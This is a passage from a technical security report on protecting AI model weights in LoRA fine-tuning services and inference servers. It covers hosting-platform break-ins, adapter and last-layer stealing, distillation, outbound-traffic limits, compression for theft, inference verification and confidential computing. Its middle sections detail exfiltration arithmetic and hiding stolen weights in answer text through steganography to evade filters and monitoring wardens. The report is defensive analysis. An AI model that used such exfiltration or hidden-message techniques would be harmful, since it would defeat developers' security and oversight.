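Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids the extra copies. Training leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A. The fine-tuned model uses W + BA in place of W. Suppose W is 8,192 × 8,192, or 67.1 million weights. At rank 16, A is 16 × 8,192 and B is 8,192 × 16, so together they add 262,144 weights, or 0.39% of the number in W. The rank limits how much the adapter can change the model, because A reduces the 8,192 incoming numbers to 16 and B expands those 16 back to 8,192.

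*Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) puts an adapter at 0.1% to 1% of the model's size. At 0.39%, an adapter for the example model takes up 3.9 GB, and a hundred take up 390 GB. If the base model is secret, a stolen adapter is worth much less than a stolen fully fine-tuned model, because the thief cannot run the adapter without the base model.

### One base model, many adapters

A provider can merge an adapter into the base model by adding BA to W before serving starts, which takes no extra time per token. But according to *CaraServe* (2024), a base model can merge with only one adapter at a time, so serving n merged versions requires n copies of the base.

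The alternative is to keep the parts separate and compute y = Wx + B(Ax). If three banks have requests in the same batch, the accelerator reads W once, multiplies it by all three inputs, and then adds each bank's own B(Ax). *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that the adapter products don't fit into the shared multiplication. Two research systems from 2023, Punica and S-LoRA, therefore introduced special GPU programs for them.

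With many adapters in use on NVIDIA A100 GPUs, Punica produced 12 times as many tokens as the serving systems of the time, and added only 2 milliseconds per token. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) served thousands of adapters from one GPU, with up to four times the throughput of vLLM's simple adapter support at the time. It keeps all adapters in host memory and copies only those that the current batch needs to the GPU. On the AMD machine, each accelerator would receive about 0.5 GB of a 3.9 GB adapter, and the transfer would take about 8 milliseconds at the link's peak speed. Replacing the entire model would take about two seconds.

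The technique soon spread to other engines. *Compress then Serve* (2024) used Punica's code within vLLM. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public demonstration that served 25 fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to thousands of users from a single A100. The demonstration's engine, LoRAX, loads adapters from storage when they are requested.

Sharing a base model among adapters helps keep its weights secret by reducing the number of copies. Forty lightly used adapters might need one replica instead of forty, which leaves 1 TB of readable base weights instead of 40 TB. But the shared engine holds all forty customers' adapters, prompts and KV caches in one process, so an attacker who exploits an engine flaw to run code there can reach all of them. Hardware isolation around the whole process doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't separate one customer's data from another's.

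S-LoRA stores adapters and KV caches in one pool of equal-sized memory pages. In each layer, an adapter matrix of rank 16 takes 16 pages, as do the cached keys or values for 16 tokens. This wastes little memory, but if the server tracks the pages incorrectly, it could apply one customer's adapter to another's request. Such an error is plausible because the GRIEF tests found mix-ups between requests in vLLM and SGLang.

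### What the service adds to plain inference

Thiergart and colleagues group fine-tuning with training and inference as work that needs direct access to the weights. A LoRA job leaves the base weights unchanged, but it reads them throughout training, so it needs a readable copy. It also normally writes files of several gigabytes, and stolen weights are harder to notice among such files than among the short texts an inference server sends out.

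The table shows what each addition puts at risk.

| Addition | Base weights | Adapter | Other customers' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training jobs | At risk on every machine that runs a job | At risk while the job writes it | At risk if jobs share machines, storage or permissions |
| Customers' training examples | At risk only through a flaw in the software that reads them | Malicious examples can spoil it | At risk if someone breaks into the shared data store |
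| Customers' code, containers or unsafe model files | At risk if they run near the weights | At risk | At risk |
| More stored versions | At risk if each is a complete copy | At risk | At risk if a stolen version reveals its training data |
| Feedback such as loss values | Little added risk | At risk if the provider wants to hide it from the customer | Little added risk |
| Downloadable adapters | Little added risk, but the file reveals matrix sizes | Out of the provider's control | Little added risk if only the owner can download it |

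Whether customers supply examples or code matters most for the base weights. Customers who can supply a training program or container can run code of their choice inside the service, while those who supply only text influence the numbers in the adapter but run only the provider's own software. A developer that accepts files from customers also loses the protection of loading only its own models.

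A loss value measures how far the model's predictions were from the training examples. The customer can therefore use it to learn something about the model's output probabilities, even if the inference interface hides them. Learning about the base weights from outputs is a broader problem that also affects plain inference.

A downloaded adapter reveals part of the base model's architecture. If the adapter's A matrix has 8,192 columns, the base model matrix it modifies must have 8,192 columns too, and the number of adapter pairs gives a minimum for the number of layers. This information helps someone who already has stolen weights more than someone who has none.

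### Break-ins on hosting platforms

Most public evidence about these risks comes from platforms that run models for many customers. Security researchers have repeatedly used malicious models to gain access that the platforms should have blocked.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and running models, let users upload models as pickle files, the format behind the ShadowMQ flaws. Wiz uploaded an altered copy of GPT-2, an OpenAI model with public weights. When Hugging Face loaded it, Wiz's code ran on the platform's shared infrastructure. Wiz obtained internal secrets there and says an attacker could have used this access to reach other customers' private models. Hugging Face already scanned pickle files and labelled dangerous ones, but still ran them because many developers relied on the format.

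Wiz also found that Hugging Face kept customers' program images in a shared store. One customer's build job could read and overwrite other customers' images, so an attacker could have copied or altered their applications.

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a similar problem at Replicate, another hosting platform. Wiz uploaded a malicious container and reached a queue that held many customers' requests. In a test on a second account of their own, the researchers read a prompt and its answer and showed that they could change the answer. An attacker could also have sent questions to customers' private models, which would have exposed the models' behaviour but not their weights. Replicate says it fixed the problem within 24 hours of speaking with Wiz, just over two weeks after the first report, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

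Replicate is also a case study in Black Hat's *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (2025), conference slides about a flaw that exposed a host's files to a container. According to the slides, controlling the container image is enough for the attack to succeed, and a platform that runs its customers' containers gives them that control by design.

The most direct evidence of adapter theft concerns Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models. In *ModeLeak*, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, deployed a malicious model in their own test project. They used the permissions it gave them to copy the files of every other model deployed in the project. These included adapters for language models, even though Google had disabled the export function for those models. The researchers do not report copying the language models' base weights.

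Unit 42 found a separate flaw in Vertex AI's custom training jobs. Code in a job ran with permission to read all of the project's stored files and data tables, far more than the job needed. Both attacks exposed the assets of a single project and required someone to run a malicious model or job inside it. Google has fixed both flaws.

A later attack required no access to the victim's project. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes a missing ownership check in Google's upload software that let an outsider replace a customer's model with a malicious one. The outsider had to know the project's identifier, and the customer had to be relying on a default storage location that had not yet been created. Once the customer deployed the model, the attacker's code ran in the serving environment. In his tests, Hadad could then read files from other deployments in the same Google-managed project,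 including a complete model with trained weights. He reported the flaw on 5 March 2026, and Google completed its fixes on 15 April.

These researchers reached, or could have reached, models and adapters belonging to the platforms' customers. None reports obtaining a leading developer's closed base weights. Their results are therefore strong evidence that adapters and private models are at risk on shared platforms, but only indirect evidence about base weights. A closed developer would face the same risk if it ran customers' code on machines that hold its weights.

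None of the attacks used an adapter file, but an adapter saved in the pickle format can carry instructions just as a full model can. An engine that loads adapters on demand would execute those instructions while serving other customers, with the base weights already in memory.

### Copying an adapter through queries

An attacker may also be able to imitate an adapter without breaking into the service. *StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on image classifiers that each had a public base model and a secret rank-4 adapter. The attacker knew the category names, such as types of room, and queried the classifier up to 10,000 times with AI-generated pictures. The attacker then trained a new adapter to give the same answers.

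Wang and colleagues measured success as the copy's accuracy divided by the original's. With the same base model, their most refined method scored between 83% and 97% on five image collections. The best result was 96.6%, where the copy classified 82.6% of indoor scenes correctly and the original classified 85.5%. With a different base model, the same method scored 49% to 76%. The paper's abstract suggests that the 96.6% result also holds with a different base model, but its detailed results do not support this.

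The public base model appears to account for much of the success. An earlier method scored 95.2% on the same indoor scenes with the same base model, but 65.3% with a different one. A thief who wants to imitate an adapter for a closed language model has to start from a different base, so the lower figure is more relevant. Even that may be too high, since choosing among 67 types of room is much easier to imitate than writing free text. The copies reproduce the adapter's behaviour but not its weights.

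*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies fine-tuning in which the provider wants to hide its adapter from the customer who supplies the training examples. Some earlier methods for private fine-tuning show the customer intermediate results from inside the model during training. From one training step on 32 examples, a customer could build a copy that agreed with the provider's adapter on 99.2% of test inputs. This test used RoBERTa-large, a small language model with public weights, to classify short texts.

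With other methods, the customer saw only the model's scores for each possible answer. Copies made from these scores agreed with the original on about 94% of inputs, but this figure overstates what the scores revealed, because on three of the four tasks a customer could reach up to 92.2% by training a model on the same examples without any feedback. The scores helped more on the hardest task, where the best copies reached 82.9% to 93.0%, compared with at most 72.4% without feedback.

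A customer of a commercial service often sees only the average loss for each batch of examples, which reveals much less than a score for every possible answer. The customer usually also has the right to use the resulting adapter, so the provider has less reason to hide it. The results of Xie and colleagues matter more to a provider that keeps improving its own adapter with other companies' data.

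### Defences and what they cost

The provider can refuse to run customers' code. It then accepts only training examples and a few settings, and trains the adapter with its own software. This removes the route that the researchers used on the hosting platforms. Customers can't use their own training methods, but the restriction doesn't slow down inference.

Safe file formats also take little effort to adopt. Safetensors, for example, stores only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged. The provider still has to check that the matrices have the expected sizes, and customers with old pickle files have to convert them in a separate environment that has no access to anyone's weights.

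Isolating training jobs from each other limits the damage a malicious one can do. Each job needs its own identity, with permission only to read one customer's examples and write one adapter. The job in Vertex AI had far broader permissions. Narrow permissions require little beyond the work of setting them up, but giving every job its own machines has a larger drawback, because each job then needs another readable copy of the base model.

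The same conflict arises in serving, where a separate engine for each customer would keep their adapters apart but create more copies of the base weights. At the rent DeepSeek assumes, forty engines would cost about $15,400 a day, compared with $384 for one shared replica. Separation adds less cost for a customer with enough traffic to use a replica's full capacity.

A provider can partially isolate customers who share an engine. *Mirage* (2026) describes giving each user a separate cache for the beginnings of prompts, so that other users can't infer a prompt from how quickly the engine responds. When several users' prompts begin the same way, the engine then has to process that beginning once for each user. Separate caches use fewer resources than separate engines, but they don't protect against someone who can run code in the shared process.

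Query limits slow imitation. In one test by Wang and colleagues, returning only the chosen category, without probabilities, reduced the copy's accuracy from 75% to 67%. They also trained two different adapters for the same task and chose one at random for each query. This cut an older attack's accuracy from 71% to 21%, but their most refined attack lost only about 10 percentage points when it used the same base model. This defense also requires the provider to train and store twice as many adapters.

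The strictest proposals would make a public fine-tuning service hard to offer. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows only signed code near the most sensitive weights. Outside data must stay in a separate area until it passes automated checks and human review. At ten seconds per example, reviewing the bank's 5,000 examples would take one person about 14 hours. The draft warns that current methods cannot reliably detect malicious training data from a sophisticated attacker.

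## How much of a model can leave through a server's outbound traffic?

A public model service sends out text all day, so someone who wants the weights may try to get them through its answers. An ordinary customer can only infer something about the weights from those answers, but an attacker who controls a server can put pieces of the weights into them. The main limit on how much the attacker can take is then how much text the server sends.

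### What a customer can work out from answers

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted exact information about the weights of commercial models through public interfaces, and say they were the first to do so. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last matrix of two of its older models, spending about $4 on queries for ada and about $12 for babbage.

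The last matrix turns the model's internal list of numbers into a score for every token. If the internal list has 8,192 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, only 8,192 of the 100,000 scores can vary independently, and the matrix fixes the rest. With enough lists of scores, an outsider can work out how many scores vary independently, which gives the model's width (the length of its internal list), and then reconstruct the matrix.

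Carlini and colleagues recovered the matrix only up to an unknown transformation, which no number of queries can determine. For example, doubling every weight in the matrix and halving every number that enters it would leave the scores the same.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" also reports the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers found for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed both figures. The researchers estimated that extracting the models' full final-layer matrices would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not extract them. The attack needed an interface that let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and it was about ten times cheaper if the interface also reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

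Even a fully successful attack recovers only the last matrix, which at the sizes above has 819 million weights, or 0.08% of the trillion in the example model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, because those layers contain operations that are not simple multiplications.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive, but did not close every route. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reports that OpenAI's interface still offers score adjustments and the probability of the most likely token. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) recovers information about the scores from the chosen tokens alone, if users can adjust the scores. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes disturbing the scores slightly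 so that an outsider miscounts how many are independent.

This later work refines what is known about the last layer but doesn't extend the theft to the rest of the model. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), for example, analyses when an outsider can narrow down the unknown transformation. It is harder to judge how well the providers' countermeasures work. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of model services in *From Models to Services* and found that researchers test defences on production services less than half as often as they test attacks.

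### Distillation copies behaviour

In distillation, someone collects a model's answers and trains their own model to imitate them. The new model has different weights and may have a different architecture. Its owner can run and alter it freely, but does not have the original model.

The main disagreement is over how good a copy someone can make by querying a model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) says that distilled models typically perform much worse than the original. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) warns that large-scale querying can gradually reproduce most of a model's behaviour and reduce its commercial value. Both may be right, since a copy can be clearly worse and still take customers. Carlini and colleagues (2024) left open whether stealing exact weights through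 queries added much to the danger that distillation already posed.

Limits on outgoing data do little against distillation. At about 4 bytes per token, a billion tokens of answers take up only 4 GB, or 0.4% of the size of the 1 TB example model. The requests can also look like normal use. Rinberg and colleagues recommend capping each user's queries, hiding exact probabilities and restricting the settings that let users draw varied answers from the model. Identity checks help too, because without them someone can spread the queries over many accounts.

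The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues treats the outputs of the most sensitive models as assets to protect, partly because an adversary could train another model on them (distillation). Outputs can be kept inside a closed research network, but a company that sells a model's answers has to send them to customers.

### The arithmetic of outbound traffic

Suppose an attacker has taken over a server, for example through a flaw in its inference engine, and the network allows only answers to leave. The attacker can still extract the weights by replacing answers with pieces of the model, which an accomplice collects through ordinary customer accounts.

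At 10,000 tokens per second and 4 bytes per token, a machine sends out 40 kB per second. At that rate, the 1 TB example model would take about 289 days to leave. The fleet of 1,250 machines sends 50 MB per second, so it could send out the whole model in about 5.6 hours.

A cap on the fleet's total traffic therefore gives little protection. It has to allow at least 50 MB per second for customers at busy times. When demand falls at night, one compromised machine could use 23% of that allowance and send out the entire model in a day. A cap of 40 kB per second on each machine would prevent this.

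Per-machine caps stop working if the attacker controls the whole fleet, perhaps through the system that installs engine updates. Each machine can then send a different 800 MB piece without exceeding its own limit. To keep the 289-day figure, an operator must make it hard to take over many machines at once. The caps must also cover every way out of a machine, including the fast internal network, because an attacker could otherwise move the weights to a machine with a looser limit.

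The accomplice's accounts also limit how fast data can leave. Rinberg and colleagues recommend that servers send messages only in answer to requests, so the attacker would be able to deliver data only to accounts that ask for it. Brown and colleagues assume that an attacker could control up to 0.2% of a service's daily users before the activity became easy to notice. If those accounts received 0.2% of the answers, even an attacker with all 1,250 machines would need about 116 days. But a few large business accounts could receive a bigger share, so the operator has to limit traffic per customer as well as per machine.

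Cost is a weaker obstacle. Sending the model out as text would take 250 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the accomplice would pay $2.5 million, far less than the reported cost of training a leading model.

Answers that consist of raw weights would be easy to spot. Rinberg and colleagues describe simple filters that look for long strings of digits or for text to which a language model assigns a low probability. An attacker can evade these filters by hiding data in natural text through small choices of wording, a technique called steganography. Brown and colleagues assume that the hidden data can be a tenth of the text's size, which would lengthen the transfer to 7.9 years for one machine and 2.3 days for the fleet.

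The operator can lower the upload limit without affecting customers. For example, the server could send token numbers instead of text and let a gateway convert them. Identifying a token in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes only 17 bits, so this would roughly halve the necessary traffic. The more general idea of compressing outputs to allow a lower limit is one that Brown and colleagues credit to Greenblatt, who proposed upload limits for inference servers in 2024.

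### How far a thief can compress the weights

These times assume that the thief sends every byte of the model. Operators already compress weights for serving, but the compressed model has to run fast. Brown and colleagues point out that a thief's compressed copy does not, because the thief can spend days restoring the model after the theft.

The method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest entry from a short list of patterns. It then repeats the process on the remaining error. After the transfer, the thief rebuilds approximate weights and trains the model briefly to repair the damage. The main test used Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. The repair training used a billion tokens, compared with 7 trillion in the model's original training.

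The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25%. AQLM is a leading compression method designed for ordinary serving.

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU with the thief's method | MMLU with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
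| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The best result is the smaller model at 1.15 bits per weight, which lost only 1.6 points on MMLU. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although reducing 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights, not the repair. But MMLU understates the damage. On ordinary web text, the compressed model gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original.

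The larger model did much worse, dropping 22 points at 1.5 bits. Its repair training used only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many, which may explain the difference. The abstract's claim of up to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs" goes beyond these results. Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama-3-70B could shrink 160-fold, because its compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but they did not fully evaluate the compressed model. Larger models may well be easier to compress, as they argue, but the paper's tests do not show how a model with a trillion weights would perform after such compression.

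If the example model still worked after compression to one bit per weight, it would take up 125 GB. One machine could send that in 36 days, and the fleet in 42 minutes. Compression helps less here than in the paper because the example starts at 8 bits per weight.

Brown and colleagues use a simple formula for the transfer time in days:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the model's size in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. The example assumes a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, compression to 1/32 of the original size, 200,000 accounts, and hidden data in a tenth of the output.

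With 10 pages of text per account per day, the formula gives 6,000 days to send out the weights without compression and 188 days with it. If each account also receives one image a day, the times fall to 118 days and about 4 days. Half an hour of audio per account brings them down to 6 days and under 5 hours. Image and voice services therefore pose a greater risk than text services. Operators can produce images and audio on separate machines that do not hold the language model's weights, so the machines that do hold them need to send out only text.

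The paper also assumes a 0.1% chance of detection each day. For the text-only service, this gives the attacker a 0.2% chance of finishing without compression and an 83% chance with it. These percentages are fragile because the detection rate is a guess and doesn't rise when the attacker sends more data. Compressing the model to a thirty-second of its size also leaves only half a bit per weight, and at that level even the small test model had lost at least 8 points.

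### Three defences built into the weights

Brown and colleagues tested three changes to the weights. They trained a small model to make its weights less alike and so harder to compress. This raised the cost of compression by only 3% to 10%, which is small compared with a 14-fold saving.

A scheme first proposed by Shlegeris regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days no longer fit together. However, a thief can convert the pieces to a standard arrangement. For a single layer, researchers recovered useful weights with a few dozen training steps, but rebuilding a whole model this way was much harder. The scheme might therefore delay a thief, but it offers no clear guarantee.

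The most practical of the three is a forensic watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records the time and the machine. Adding it to one layer took 0.1 seconds on an A100 GPU, and the team recovered all 128 bits after training the model further. An operator could use the watermark to identify which machine leaked, though it cannot prevent a theft. The team did not test it against deliberate removal, and heavy compression would disturb the weights far more than the training they tried.

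### Re-running answers to find hidden data

Rinberg and colleagues developed a more direct defence, which they call inference verification. It checks whether the model produced the answers sent out. A gateway logs each request, its answer and the settings. A separate, better-protected server then reruns the model on a random sample of the logged requests and compares the results with the logged answers.

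This works because the random numbers used to choose a model's words are fully determined by a starting value, called a seed. Suppose that after "The train leaves" the model gives "at" a probability of 60%, "from" 30% and "on" 10%. The software draws a number between 0 and 1, and any number below 0.6 selects "at". If the seed gives 0.45, an uncompromised server must choose "at". If a compromised server picks "from" instead to encode a hidden bit, the text still reads as natural English, but anyone who knows the seed can tell that the word should have been "at".

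Honest servers sometimes deviate as well. If the number is 0.5999, a tiny change in the probabilities can turn "at" into "from". Chips round their results, so the probabilities can change slightly with the order of additions, which can depend on how many requests share a batch. Rinberg and colleagues asked OpenAI's 4o-mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed. About 95% of the points in the resulting tree of answers had a single continuation, about 5% had two and 0.2% had more. With Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, 99.8% of the points had a single continuation.

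The checker therefore estimates how likely an honest server would be to pick each token with that seed, and accepts tokens above a threshold rather than requiring an exact match. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in the choice between acceptable tokens.

### The security game and its bounds

Rinberg and colleagues formalise the contest as a game. The attacker controls the inference server, receives a random string of bits as long as the model's weights, and writes an answer that encodes it. A checker called the warden, which has the seed, decides whether to flag the answer. An accomplice outside then tries to rebuild the string. The attacker wins if the warden doesn't flag the answer and the accomplice gets every bit right. A good warden rarely flags honest answers and leaves the attacker with almost no better chance of winning than guessing would.

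The number of tokens the warden would accept at each position limits how much the attacker can leak. If the warden would accept any of four tokens, the attacker's choice can carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If only one token is acceptable, the choice carries no information. Adding up these limits across positions gives a limit on the total leak that holds for any hidden code, so the defender doesn't have to guess which one the attacker uses.

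The limit is tighter if the accomplice does not know the seed and the attacker has little time to search for convenient answers. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, the leak is at most about 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 16 bits for a free choice from the whole vocabulary. The paper presents this as a simplified estimate, because an attacker might find prompts that produce more ambiguous positions.

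The game requires an exact copy of the string, but a real thief would accept a compressed model, which takes fewer bits. The limit on bits per token still applies.

### Results and false alarms

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts from real conversations, generating up to 500 tokens for each prompt. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they limited the leak to less than 0.5% of what an unchecked server could send. In their example, a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200. Results were slightly worse with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

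The 0.5% is a calculated upper limit. The team did not measure a failure rate by running attacks and counting how many the checker caught.

The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻² (1%), but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). The difference matters because the rate applies to single tokens. At 0.01%, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one false alarm, while at 1% almost all would. Either way, an operator has to combine evidence from many answers before acting, and Rinberg and colleagues leave open how best to do that.

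The next table adds their result to the earlier figures. It assumes that the accomplice receives every answer, which favours the attacker.

| What carries the stolen data | Bits per token | 1 TB from one machine | 1 TB from 1,250 machines | 125 GB from one machine | 125 GB from 1,250 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entire answers | 32 | 289 days | 5.6 hours | 36 days | 42 minutes |
| A tenth of each answer | 3.2 | 7.9 years | 2.3 days | 362 days | 6.9 hours |
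| Choices that pass verification | 0.08 | 317 years | 93 days | 40 years | 12 days |

Verification makes it pointless to steal weights from one machine, even with compression. Theft from the whole fleet is still possible, but verification gives the operator days or weeks to notice it by other means.

The last row applies only to an attacker who wants to stay hidden. One who doesn't mind being discovered can send raw weights and hope to finish before anyone reacts. If verification runs an hour behind the traffic, a theft that takes 42 minutes will finish before the first alarm. The operator can hold back answers until they pass verification, which makes customers wait, or rely on traffic caps to slow the attacker until the alarm sounds.

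Checking takes fairly little compute. The verifier already has the full answer, so it can process all the tokens in one pass, typically three to ten times as efficiently as generating them. It also needs to check only a small sample. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, however many answers the service sends.

### What verification has to take for granted

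The scheme moves trust from the inference server to other systems. Rinberg and colleagues list several conditions:

- The verification server runs honest code, even though the attacker controls the inference server.
- The logs contain every outgoing answer exactly as it left, and nobody can change them later.
- The attacker can neither predict nor influence which answers the verifier will check.
- The attacker cannot choose the seeds. Otherwise they could pick seeds whose honest answers happen to encode the data.
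- The verification server does not become a new way out for the weights. It needs to send only its verdicts, so its own outbound limit can be very low.

The condition about the verification server is hard to meet, because that server needs its own readable copy of the weights. An attacker who took over the inference servers through a shared update system might take over the verification server the same way. Rinberg and colleagues suggest protecting it with separate staff, simpler software, an older version of the code or a nearly isolated network. These are easier for a verifier than for a public server, since no customer is waiting for the verifier's results.

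The scheme also does not check for signals outside the text, such as small delays between tokens, which could carry hidden data. The tests didn't cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one checks them. Some versions accept more than one plausible token, which would leave more room for hidden data.

The idea has moved somewhat beyond theory. One of its developers works at Anthropic, and the paper thanks Jacob Lagerros for insights from implementing the scheme in real-world settings, though it does not specify where.

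### Outbound limits in practice

Anthropic limits outbound traffic to protect its model weights, according to Rinberg and colleagues, who cite the company's May 2025 announcement of AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections for its more capable models. They don't say what the limit is, so outsiders cannot use their account to calculate how long a theft would take. AWS operates the machines that run Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, so AWS would have to enforce any cap there.

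Thiergart and colleagues go further with a draft in which hardware limits the flow of data out of the area that holds the weights. An attacker who controls the software there cannot raise the limit. The draft also calls for monitoring of traffic and hidden messages, but the limit is the final barrier and still holds if every attempt to detect the theft fails.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by keeping data-heavy systems inside the protected area and sending out only what people need. For instance, a system could remove the model's intermediate reasoning from each answer or combine many results into one.

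The draft assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the server, and calls for other controls where this is false. The assumption is plausible for internal research. Outbound traffic must be capped at about 4 kB per second for the example model to take at least a year to leave, even if it is compressed to 125 GB. That cap allows 1,000 tokens per second, or about 86,000 tokens per day for each of 1,000 researchers.

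A popular public service cannot keep its total output below the size of the model. The 1,250 machines send out 4.3 TB a day, more than four times the model's size. DeepSeek's service generated 168 billion tokens in a day, which is about 672 GB of text at 4 bytes per token, and the model it was running was 670 GB. A public service can still limit the output of each machine and to each customer, but a cap of 4 kB per second would cut a single machine's output by 90%.

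## How can a machine use weights that its operator cannot read?

Limits on outbound traffic slow a thief who already controls a server. Confidential computing acts earlier, by preventing whoever controls the server from reading the weights. The machine still computes with readable weights, but only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the hardware that the operating system, the hypervisor and the administrators cannot read. The developer encrypts the model and releases the key only to a TEE that proves which code it is running.

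### Isolated memory

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two TEE technologies for server processors, each isolate a whole virtual machine. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that it creates internally and never reveals to software. Programs inside the virtual machine run normally because the processor decrypts data when reading it. The hypervisor can still start, pause or stop the virtual machine, but it gets only ciphertext if it copies the memory. An administrator who dumps the memory to a file, or a network card that reads it directly, also gets only ciphertext.

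A TEE also has to disable debugging tools, which could otherwise pause a program at any instruction and display its data. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators leave HBM unencrypted, so their isolation depends on blocking outside access to it.

### Measured start-up and attestation

Isolation alone does not protect the weights, because it hides whatever program the TEE runs, even a malicious one. An operator could use the TEE to run a program that decrypts the weights and sends them out. The developer therefore needs to know what the TEE is running before releasing the key.

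The machine collects this evidence as it starts. Each stage computes a hash of the next stage, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the code changes, and only then hands over control. A protected register combines the fingerprints:

new value = H(old value, fingerprint of the next stage)

Suppose the register starts at 0, and the firmware, the operating system and the inference program have the fingerprints a, b and c. The final value is H(H(H(0, a), b), c). Modifying the operating system changes b and therefore the final value. The modified system cannot hide the change, because the firmware recorded the new b before the system ran, and software can add to the register but not overwrite it.

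The hardware then signs the result, producing a report called an attestation. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each Blackwell GPU has a private signing key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacturing and never exposes to software, firmware or the host. A verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. On NVIDIA's systems, the evidence covers both the GPU and the processor's TEE.

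This check typically happens once, at start-up, so it does not slow down individual requests. Afterwards, the developer relies on the isolation to keep anyone from changing the code. An attestation identifies the code but does not show that it is safe, so an approved program with a bug in its image decoder still has a valid attestation.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic combine these parts into a complete design in their white paper of June 2025. They call the program inside the TEE an enclave. If a developer wanted to run the 1 TB example model on a rented machine, the process would be as follows:

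1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random data key. A key service then encrypts, or wraps, the data key with a second key that it never gives out. The encrypted weights and the wrapped data key can go into ordinary cloud storage.
2. The host starts the enclave and copies the encrypted weights into it. The enclave has no network connection of its own, so programs on the host carry its messages.
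3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware includes the public key in the attestation that it signs.
4. The enclave sends the attestation and the wrapped data key to the key service over an encrypted connection.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with its list of approved programs. It should refuse an enclave in debugging mode, because the host can read that enclave's memory.
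6. The key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
7. The enclave recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and loads them.
8. The enclave starts to answer requests.

The host handles every message but never gets the data key. If it replaced the enclave's public key with its own, the hardware's signature would no longer match. Resending an old attestation would not help much, because the key service would encrypt the data key for an enclave that no longer exists. However, an attacker who had extracted the old enclave's private key could still decrypt the data key. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* prevents such replays by requiring the signed evidence to include a nonce, a fresh random number from the verifier.

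The enclave program does not need to be secret, because it contains no weights or keys. The same program can load many different models, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed enclave would rarely need to change.

They also recommend logging every key release and, for especially dangerous models, keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. Keeping it offline is practical for a model with a few replicas. If each machine in the fleet of 1,250 restarted once a day, the key service would receive a request about every 69 seconds and could hardly ever be offline.

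### Including the accelerator

A TEE on the main processor does not protect weights once they move to the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two approaches, each with two versions. In the first, the accelerator has its own TEE. In the second, which they call bridging, the processor's TEE treats an ordinary accelerator as an extension of itself.

| Arrangement | Where the weights are first decrypted | Link to the accelerator | What else can expose the weights |
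|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator's TEE only | In the accelerator | Encrypted | Little on the host, which only passes along ciphertext |
| TEEs on both chips | In the processor's TEE, which encrypts them again for the accelerator | Encrypted | The processor and the program in its TEE |
| Bridging, with access reserved for the enclave | In the processor's TEE | Unencrypted | The processor, the access controls and anyone who can record the link |
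| Bridging, with a whole virtual machine as the TEE | In the virtual machine | Unencrypted | The same, plus the virtual machine's operating system and services |

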